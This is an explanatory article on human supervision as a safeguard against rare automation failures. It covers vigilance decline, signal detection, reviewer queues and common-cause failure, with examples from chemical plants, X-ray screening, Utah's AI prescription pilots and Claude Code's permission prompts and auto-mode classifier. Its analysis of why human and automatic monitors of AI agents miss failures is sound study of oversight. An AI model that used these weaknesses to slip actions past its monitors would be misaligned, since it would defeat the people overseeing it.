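# Human supervisors as a safeguard against rare failures, and the automatic protections to keep beside them

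## What a human supervisor is asked to do when automation rarely fails

Human supervision of automation means having a person watch a machine that does a job by itself and step in when it goes wrong. Airliners, power stations, chemical plants, cars that steer themselves and AI programs that write software all run this way at least part of the time. The machine nearly always works, so the supervisor spends most of a shift with nothing to correct.

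In a hypothetical chemical plant, a computer holds a reactor at a steady temperature by opening and closing a cooling valve. It makes thousands of adjustments a day and gets them right for months. Then a cooling pipe starts to clog. The computer keeps opening the valve further to compensate, so the temperature on the control room display stays flat while the spare cooling capacity shrinks. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature climbs, and the operator has a few minutes to notice the rise, work out the cause and shut the reactor down.

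This operator is a *human backstop*, a person relied on to notice and stop a failure that the automation has not handled. The plant may also have a trip switch that cuts the feed of chemicals when the temperature passes a set value. The switch is an *automatic protection*, a limit or action that prevents or reduces harm without anyone having to notice the failure. Engineers often use both, and the two tend to fail for different reasons, such as the operator looking at another screen or the switch having a broken sensor.

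### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can intervene before, during or after an action. Anthropic, an AI company, chose the first for its coding agent Claude Code, a program that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as purposefully conservative, required the user to approve every file write and shell command through a request called a *permission prompt*. Nothing happens until the user agrees, so in principle the user can take as long as they like to decide. But the prompts interrupt the work, so users can't leave a long task to run unattended, and some developers switch the checks off.

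Under the second arrangement, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. The plant operator and the driver of a car that steers itself both work this way, at a pace set by the machine and its surroundings. Users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions towards watching them as they gain experience. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Digital Watch's summary of Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let more steps through automatically and also interrupt more often. They may interrupt more because they are better at spotting problems, but also because they had no earlier chance to object. A count of interruptions doesn't show how many bad actions were completed.

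Reviewing a case afterwards can prevent harm in later cases, but it comes too late for the case under review unless someone can undo the harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make roughly this distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, between "real-time" and "systemic" oversight. A radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient, while a developer provides systemic oversight by tracking the system's accuracy over many patients and retraining it when accuracy drops.

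Utah allows a company called Legion to use AI to renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, under conditions set by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI must match their decisions in more than 98% of cases, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, with a threshold above 99%, or at most nine disagreements. The programme then moves to random monthly samples. These limits are strict for the AI, but they don't test the reviewers, since a physician who approved every request unread would produce 100% agreement. Utah runs a similar pilot with the company Doctronic. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy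 and law, considers the staged review one of that pilot's meaningful safeguards but is concerned that nobody plans an independent evaluation.

### What a catch requires

To stop a failure, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to act, and have both enough time and a control that works. Gaube and colleagues list similar conditions: the information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

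Operators can notice a failure only if it produces a visible sign. In the imagined plant, the temperature display was useless for most of the failure because the computer was correcting for the change that would have revealed the clog. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. When there is a visible sign, catching it takes *vigilance*, the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long watch. Vigilance tends to fall as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Operators may also develop *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants because it usually works. An operator whose vigilance has faded can miss a change while looking straight at the screen, whereas a complacent operator looks less often, which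 is partly excusable because every earlier check found nothing.

To understand a failure, an operator needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An operator who sees the temperature rise and wrongly blames a faulty thermometer has noticed the failure without understanding it. An operator who does understand it may still hesitate to act, because a needless shutdown costs money and someone will be held responsible. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act among the things an overseer needs, and warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the machine's output quickly.

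The supervisor has to do all of this within the *time budget*, the time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which action still helps. The control also has to work, and the supervisor needs the authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of human control" for cases where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A stop button that takes effect only after the current step has finished would be a small example. Any one of these faults is enough to make the intervention fail, so a clear display or a prominent button is weak evidence that it will succeed.

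### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's five-page paper makes an argument, mostly about process plants, based on earlier studies and knowledge of how operators work. It contains no new experiment. It starts with designers who regard people as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection". Almost everywhere, these tasks include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

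Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. "Impossible" is rather strong, since the share of signals people detect declines but does not drop to zero. Bainbridge inferred that an automatic alarm with a sound must handle the basic monitoring. But then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and the old practice of making operators log the readings by hand does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

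A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than an operator and take more factors into account, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's when they differ. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The problem is most serious for fast decisions with many variables, and less so where recognising a wrong result is easier than producing a right one. For example, a person who could not have written a program may still see that it is about to delete the wrong folder.

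Taking over is also hard because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. A once-expert operator who has spent years watching may be a novice again in an emergency. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people build that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know the plant's present state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once on an alarm doesn't have that time. The process is also behaving unusually by then, so controlling it takes more skill than on an ordinary day.

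The job is also unpleasant. Bainbridge calls it "very boring but very responsible", and it gives operators no chance to practise what the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Better automation makes all of this harder. When failures are rarer, the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to expect trouble, and the failures that remain are more likely to be ones nobody foresaw. Bainbridge ended the list of ironies by suggesting that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

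Better automation can reduce accidents even if it makes supervisors worse at catching failures. If failures become a hundred times rarer while the supervisor's chance of catching each one halves, far fewer get through than before. But the supervisor is then a less reliable backstop when a failure does occur, and a safety plan that assumes they are as likely to catch it as before is wrong.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem worse. They extend the idea to training, procedures, design and automation itself, which are the main tools of human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines and work to people. In Bainbridge's earlier example, plants train operators to follow written instructions, then keep them in the control room to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

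The argument has recently returned in discussions of AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user is both customer and overseer, and faces plans, tool calls and output that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities needed to oversee it. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on fading skills comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than from people watching for failures. It is plausible that overseers lose skills in the same way, but this has not yet been well tested. Agents may be a harder case in one respect, because Bainbridge's operators had once run the plant by hand, whereas someone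 can supervise a coding agent without ever having learned to program.

### Why "a human is in the loop" does not measure protection

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several sources. In aviation, it meant someone who prevents unintended harm; in debates on autonomous weapons, someone who authorises a grave action; and in machine learning, someone whose responses help train the system. In all of these, the phrase means that a person fills a certain post, regardless of what share of failures that person stops.

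People in the same supervisory role can behave very differently depending on what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Measuring how well reviewers catch dangerous commands requires showing them commands known to be dangerous and counting how many they stop. When Anthropic did this with paid testers, they stopped 13.6%. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The difference between approving actions and reducing harm matters in practice now that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems.

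### Protections that need nobody's attention

Automatic protections come in three broad sorts. One is a *hard limit*, which prevents a machine from taking a particular action. For example, the AI in Utah's Legion programme has no authority to write new prescriptions, change doses or prescribe controlled substances, even when there seems to be a good reason to. A mechanical interlock that keeps a machine from starting while its guard is open is also a hard limit.

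A *detector that acts* looks for danger and responds by itself, as automatic emergency braking does in cars. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (a model trained to sort safe actions from risky ones) checks each step and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Some rules that look like hard limits also depend on a detector. Anthropic puts sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the classifier should never approve, but the rule holds only when the classifier recognises that an action would do this.

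Other measures *make the harm smaller or reversible* when a failure happens. When Anthropic graded harmful actions by severity, it gave 0 out of 10 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. A backup, or a rule that the agent works only on a copy, can reduce a database deletion to an inconvenience, but no backup can undo a leak.

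An alarm helps a human backstop notice a problem, but it protects nothing if nobody responds. Many systems combine human and automatic safeguards. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the person receives only the cases that the automation could not settle, much as in the plants Bainbridge described. Doctronic's pilot keeps the safeguards more separate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase, while hard stops independently block controlled substances. If a tired practitioner approves a request for one, the block should still hold.

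Anyone who assigns a person to supervise an automatic system must therefore decide how to make that supervision work and which failures must be handled without it. Bainbridge offered an early answer to the second question, based mainly on how much time a failure allows. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond by hand. When failures are somewhat faster, operators may gain time by using responses they have practised until automatic, provided their training covers every type of failure. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process at all.

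## Calculating how much a human supervisor adds

A plant with both an operator and a trip switch can estimate how often a failure will get past the two of them. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

*harm per year = failures per year × chance that the operator misses a failure × chance that the trip fails, given that the operator missed*

Each chance is a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. "Missing" covers everything from not noticing a failure to pressing the right button too late.

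Suppose the imagined chemical plant has ten failures a year that its computer cannot handle. The operator misses one in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. With neither safeguard, the plant would have ten accidents a year. The operator alone would bring that down to one a year, and the trip alone to one a decade. If the two fail independently, the plant with both would have 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century.

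### One cause that defeats both safeguards

Now suppose that the trip fails only when its temperature sensor freezes, and that the operator's display uses the same sensor. The trip still misses one failure in a hundred and the operator still misses one in ten, but the operator now misses every failure that the trip misses. Out of a hundred failures, the operator misses ten, and the trip also misses one of those ten, so the last term in the formula is 10% instead of 1%. The plant has an accident every decade, as it would with the trip alone, so the operator adds nothing. Giving the display its own sensor would help, but training wouldn't, because an operator who caught every other failure would still miss the ones with a frozen sensor.

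When one condition defeats two safeguards at once, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Adding more safeguards does not cure it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation in which three reviewers voted on unsafe tasks and two votes decided the outcome. The panel got 0.4% of the tasks wrong in ordinary conditions and 99.6% wrong when the reviewers shared a faulty observation.

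Two safeguards can also fail together even if they share no parts, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this for a computer aid that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. If the person and the machine judge each case separately, the chance that both miss a case is the product of their average miss rates plus a *covariance*, which is positive when cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

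The example uses invented but realistic figures for women who have cancer. The aid misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. On easy cancers, the human reader misses 14% when the aid has marked the right feature and 18% when it has not. On difficult cancers, those rates rise to 40% and 90%. If nine cancers in ten are easy, readers miss about 19% of all cancers but 46% of those the aid has missed. Using the 19% figure to predict how often readers will miss cancers that the aid has missed would therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of about two and a half.

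By the same figures, a better aid would help mainly on difficult cancers. Cutting its misses tenfold on easy cancers would lower the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cases without it. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the rate to 17.1%. Even a perfect aid would leave it at 16.6%, unless the readers changed too. Strigini and colleagues caution that the gap between 40% and 90% may mean that readers depend on the aid, or only that the "difficult" group mixes cancers that readers and the aid both tend to catch with cancers that both tend to miss.

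An organisation can measure this dependence by planting known failures. For AI-written software, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the share of the AI's own flaws that a reviewer misses by the share of flaws from another source that the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means the AI and the reviewer fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The equivalent ratio is 10 in the plant with the shared sensor and about 2.5 in the X-ray example. Ghanem also argues that the way an organisation arranges the review can make people less independent. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view may adopt its mistakes. For a similar reason, Strigini and colleagues favoured having the reader examine the X-ray without the machine's output first, though they doubted that busy readers would keep to this procedure.

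### Telling a failure from normal running

An operator's chance of missing a failure depends on how well they can tell a failure from normal operation and how much evidence they want before acting. *Signal detection theory* separates these two factors. Psychologists have long applied it to people watching radar screens, and Gaube and colleagues use it to describe the monitoring of AI systems.

The theory reduces everything the operator sees at one moment to a single number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. During normal running, this number varies randomly around zero, following a bell curve. During a failure, it follows a bell curve of the same shape centred on a higher value. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), is the operator's *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The curves overlap, so a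 moderately high value could come from either.

The operator therefore needs a cut-off, the *criterion*, and raises the alarm when the evidence exceeds it. The result is a hit, a miss, a false alarm, or a correct decision to do nothing. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only greater sensitivity, for instance from a clearer display, can reduce both misses and false alarms.

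Where the criterion should sit depends on how common failures are and what each mistake costs. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of research on vigilance, gives the standard formula. If correct decisions carry no bonus of their own, it reduces to

*β = (chance of normal running ÷ chance of failure) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

The operator should act only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a failure as under normal running. The best cut-off on the evidence scale is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the same calculation to a person and an automated detector, which may use different thresholds.

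If an operator has a sensitivity of 2, half of the cases are failures, and missing a failure is as bad as raising a false alarm, then β is 1 and the best cut-off is 1, halfway between the peaks of the two curves. The operator catches 84% of failures and raises a false alarm on 16% of normal cases. If only 1% of cases are failures, β is 99 and the best cut-off moves to about 3.3, beyond the peak of the failure curve. The operator then catches about 10% of failures, with the same eyesight and effort as before. When both mistakes are equally bad, ignoring most of the weak evidence is the right policy, because nearly all of it comes from normal cases.

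If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of failures, so the cut-off returns to 1 and the operator again catches 84% of them. But in 10,000 cases this operator raises about 1,650 alarms to catch 84 failures, so only about one alarm in twenty is real.

| Share of cases that are failures | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Sensitivity (d′) | Failures caught | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
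|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 84% | 793 | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 10% | 5 | 67% |
| 1% | 99 | 2 | 84% | 1,571 | 5% |
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 49% | 12 | 80% |

In the last row, better information raises the operator's sensitivity from 2 to 3, so the operator catches almost five times as many failures, with seven more false alarms. Telling the operator to be more careful mostly moves the criterion instead.

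People shift their criterion when failures become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage images or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, but failures in many automated systems are rarer than that.

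A count of catches can't measure a supervisor on its own. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejects everything detects every error, so a test needs harmless cases as well. To calculate sensitivity, which is how well the supervisor tells errors from good work, the tester converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on the bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and wrongly rejects 16% of good work has a sensitivity of about 2. A more suspicious reviewer who catches 98% of errors but wrongly rejects half of the good work has about the same sensitivity. Short tests also need a correction, because a perfect score would imply infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number caught and one to the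 number of errors, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* also extends the theory to a person who works with an automated checker. Each independent source of evidence adds to the total precision, and sensitivity grows with the square root of that total. Suppose the checker contributes 5 units of precision, a skilled person 3 and other evidence 1. Sensitivity to an error of size 1 is then 3, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the pair misses 9% of errors. If the person loses all skill, misses rise to 21%, which a busy organisation might not notice. The person's skill makes a bigger difference if the checker breaks down, when misses rise to 36% with a skilled person and 74% with an unskilled one.

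Gawron reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent questioned several of the theory's assumptions in 1971. The two curves may not have the same spread. People may not be able to combine different kinds of evidence into one number, and they don't know exactly how likely each reading is during a failure. This last objection is particularly serious for automation because the failures that reach the operator are often new, so nobody knows where the second curve lies.

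### Workload as a queue

A supervisor who could recognise a failure may still reach it too late. Suppose one reviewer oversees twenty AI agents and each agent makes three requests an hour, for a total of 60. If each request takes 45 seconds on average, the reviewer could handle 80 an hour and is busy 75% of the time. Many requests still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly, often while the reviewer is dealing with another.

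In the simplest queue model, the average time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With twenty agents this is 1/(80 − 60) of an hour, or three minutes, most of it waiting. With 24 agents, 72 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. The average request then takes seven and a half minutes, two and a half times as long as with twenty agents.

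If agents stop and wait for approval, the delay mainly costs money. If they carry on while the reviewer looks, the reviewer has to decide before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose that happens two minutes after the request arrives. In this model, 51% of requests take longer than two minutes with 20 agents, and 77% do with 24. Even with 16 agents, when the average is just under two minutes, about a third of decisions come too late. A reviewer with 20 agents who would recognise 84% of bad actions would stop only about 41% of them in time, and fewer if the bad ones take longer to judge.

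Saephan and Sadler (2025) list the model's assumptions in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. Tasks arrive at random, and both the times between arrivals and the times to complete a task follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. One operator does all the work, and the queue can grow without limit. Calculating lateness also requires assuming that the operator takes requests in order of arrival. Real agents do not fully meet these assumptions. An agent waiting for an answer raises no new requests, which shortens the queue, while a network fault that stalls all twenty agents at once lengthens it.

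Saephan and Sadler, who work at NASA, used the model to estimate how long radio calls would take for one remote pilot in charge of several air taxis. They took the length of calls from an earlier simulator study with twelve pilots and simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft. As the fleet grew from four aircraft to twelve, the share of time the pilot was busy rose from 28% to 80%. The average time to complete a call rose from about 20 seconds to 70, including a wait that rose from 6 seconds to 56. In one session with twelve aircraft, the pilot talked without a break for eleven and a half minutes. These figures are optimistic, since the simulated pilot needed no time to switch from one aircraft to the next.

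Queues get longer when task times vary more, even if the average time stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a more general formula in *Queue & AI* that accounts for this variation. If every request took the reviewer of twenty agents exactly 45 seconds, the average wait would halve and the total would drop from three minutes to just under two. If a few requests took much longer than the rest, the total could easily exceed five minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo mainly study AI drafts that pass review and later come back for repair. Most drafts take little time, but the few that return take a lot, so a team can spend less time per task on average and still have a longer queue.

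Their model also links the queue to the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft. Every minute spent on one draft delays the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of a missed error will check only drafts that look risky enough. As the queue grows, the threshold rises. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common and the best threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer let more doubtful drafts through just when there were more of them. The paper calculates what an ideal reviewer would do and includes no observations of real ones. It suggests that skimming under pressure can be a sensible response to a badly staffed job, one that urging reviewers to be diligent won't change. Giving more weight to each missed error lowers the threshold again, but the extra checking then lengthens the queue.

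To limit the load on reviewers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Adding a second reviewer can cut the average time per request by much more than half. In the simple model with 24 agents, the average request takes seven and a half minutes with one reviewer and 56 seconds with two equally fast reviewers sharing the queue.

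### What a clean record proves

An operator who has never missed a failure may be very good, or may have faced very few failures. If the true chance of a miss is 1%, the chance of catching 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an operator catches all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, no misses in *n* tests shows only that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, at the same confidence level. After 30 tests without a miss, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

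The imagined plant has ten failures a year, so it would need thirty years without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. By then it would have different operators, and probably a different computer. A plant with one failure a year would need 300 years. Better automation fails less often, which leaves less evidence of how reliably a supervisor catches its failures. This is one reason industry rules limit the credit a plant may claim for a human response.

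Testing two safeguards as a pair takes even longer. About 30 tests without a miss would support the claim that the operator misses fewer than one failure in ten, and 300 would support the claim that the trip fails less than one time in a hundred. Showing directly that both fail together less than one time in a thousand would take 3,000 tests without a joint failure. Multiplying the separate results requires far fewer tests, but it assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, and the shared sensor shows how wrong that assumption can be.

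Operating records also tend to leave out the most important number, the total number of failures. A log records the failures that someone caught and the ones that caused an accident, but rarely those that nobody noticed and that did no damage. A *probe trial*, a known test failure slipped into real work, solves this problem because the tester knows the right answer. But probes make failures more common, and people who expect more failures lower their criterion. Strigini and colleagues noted the same difficulty with trials of X-ray readers. Fewer than 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, but researchers include a far higher share of women with cancer in a trial to keep it reasonably short, and readers may then behave differently than they do at work.

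### Boredom, learning and adaptation

Saephan and Sadler cite research in which operators did worse when they were busy less than 40% of the time or more than 70%, though the right range may differ between jobs. The formulas above instead assume that operators perform equally well throughout a shift and that an idle operator is always better placed to respond than a busy one. Some queue models let performance vary with workload. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, so its operators react more slowly when they have too little or too much to do. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), an operator's speed depends on how busy the operator has been, and the system decides when to hand over the next task. Such models can represent a bored operator's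 slow response more easily than a failure to look at all.

People also sometimes learn the wrong thing from the job. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers who were told after every trial whether they had been right shifted their criterion further when targets were rare, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis in which watchkeepers who get no such feedback estimate how common signals are from how often they report one. After missing a few weak signals, they conclude that signals are rarer than they thought, so they demand more evidence and miss more. Gawron found that research had not clearly separated this explanation from competing ones.

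Adaptation to other safeguards is harder to put into a formula, because improving one term changes another. Suppose the plant installs its trip and the operator, knowing it is there, relaxes and misses half of all failures instead of one in ten. If the trip and the operator fail independently, the plant still goes from one accident a year to one every twenty years. But if someone then switches the trip off for repairs and the operator stays relaxed, the plant will have accidents at a rate of five a year, five times the rate before it bought the trip. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call operators' apparent over-reliance on automation a recognised source of bad outcomes. Strigini and colleagues had earlier pointed out that if a machine's misses are already very rare, its users may never notice that it has improved,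 and so may not relax any further.

Psychologists have pooled 18 experiments on how this trade-off changes with the degree of automation, from machines that only gather information to those that choose and carry out an action. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently two things rise or fall together, but not by how much. Routine performance tended to rise with the degree of automation (+0.51), while performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over, tended to fall (−0.34). They called this the "lumberjack" effect because a taller tree falls farther. The pattern was strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although few of those experiments included a breakdown. This suggests that people who may have to take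 over should keep some part in choosing actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. In their view, simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so a pattern from small laboratory tasks may not hold in a power station's control room.

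## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Operating records seldom show how often a supervisor misses a failure. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter decides when each signal appears and so can count every miss. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time, such as the length of the watch or the rarity of the signals, to see how it affects the number of misses. But the people, tasks and stakes are usually unlike those of a control room.

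### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips as a patrol went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the air force commissioned Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why.

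For the experiment he published in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank white dial. A six-inch pointer moved round the dial one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while other accounts give 12 in half an hour. Either way, double steps made up no more than 1% of the pointer's movements.

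Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others watched the dial while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the experimenter called after an hour and urged them to try harder. Another group also had a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and the experimenter warned them to expect more signals then. The warning made no difference. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's purpose does not prevent the decline. But the improvement after the telephone call suggests that some of the loss can be reversed without a rest.

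Many later experiments found the same decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small, and almost all of it happened in about the first 35 minutes. The decline was larger when people had to follow something that moved, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Mackworth's moving pointer may therefore have made the loss of attention look bigger than it was.

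Teichner also harshly criticized the experiments. Participants had usually had little practice, and few researchers had checked how well participants could see the signal before the watch began. In some studies, people detected far more signals during the watch than would be expected from their pre-test results. Many researchers also averaged the results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid when detection declined fastest. According to the National Academies, at least half of the eventual loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

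The decline is not universal. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. Steady performance isn't necessarily good performance, since someone who misses 40% of failures in both the first minute and the last shows no decline. The people who monitored up to 36 sources missed signals throughout.

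### Why detection falls during a watch

*The vigilance decrement* reports that until about 1963, researchers defined the decrement as a rise in missed targets. When they began counting false alarms as well, they found that false alarms often fell as misses rose. In signal detection terms, people were requiring more evidence before reporting a signal, and their ability to recognise one had often not changed. The National Academies suggest that participants may be learning how rare the signals are. The ability to recognise signals seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or people have to compare what they see with something in memory.

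Some of the decrement may therefore come from how experimenters prepare participants. Practice sessions usually contain many more signals than the test that follows, so participants start out expecting too many signals and adjust during the session. Real training courses do the same, because instructors want trainees to see plenty of examples. Gawron reports that performance declines much more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, and that training with fewer signals reduces the new operators' decline. Teichner doubted that signal detection theory could settle the matter, because participants in most vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity and criterion can be badly wrong.

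A change of expectations can't explain some of the findings, such as the full recovery after a rest. Psychologists have two main explanations for the remaining loss, and these have almost opposite implications for how to design the job.

One explanation is *underload*, in which too little happens and the watcher becomes less alert and starts thinking about other things. As evidence for the role of alertness, Gawron notes that poor detection tends to accompany signs of low arousal in the body, and that stimulants, loud noise and even the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something other than what they are doing. It also describes a simulator study in which researchers asked pilots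 at set times during the approach to landing what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when they had more automation and nothing to do. They used the time they had been given for planning ahead to think about unrelated matters.

The competing explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Warm, Dember and Hancock, whom Gawron quotes, wrote in 1996 that "under load is a myth" and described vigilance tasks as "exacting, capacity-draining assignments". People who do these tasks report high mental demand and frustration, and their stress hormones rise. When they have to check, say, 30 events a minute instead of 5, they detect a smaller share of the signals and their performance declines faster, even if the same proportion of events are signals. If people missed signals only because too little was happening,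 a busier display should help.

But depletion doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a few words of encouragement should not refill an exhausted resource. It also doesn't easily explain why people watching dozens of sources for hours showed so little decline. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account that combines parts of the other two, in which monitoring would be both boring and tiring. On this view, the mind's resources stay roughly constant, but keeping them on a dull task takes self-control, and as that control weakens, more of them go to unrelated thoughts.

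Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate disengagement from reduced vigilance. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made, after waits of 8 to 92 seconds. They responded more slowly after longer waits. They looked around the display less both after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, such as blinks and eyelid opening, distinguished the two conditions. This suggests that someone can disengage during a quiet minute without having been on watch for long. Because the sample was small and covered a narrow age range, the eye measures need testing on more people before anyone could use them to monitor a real operator.

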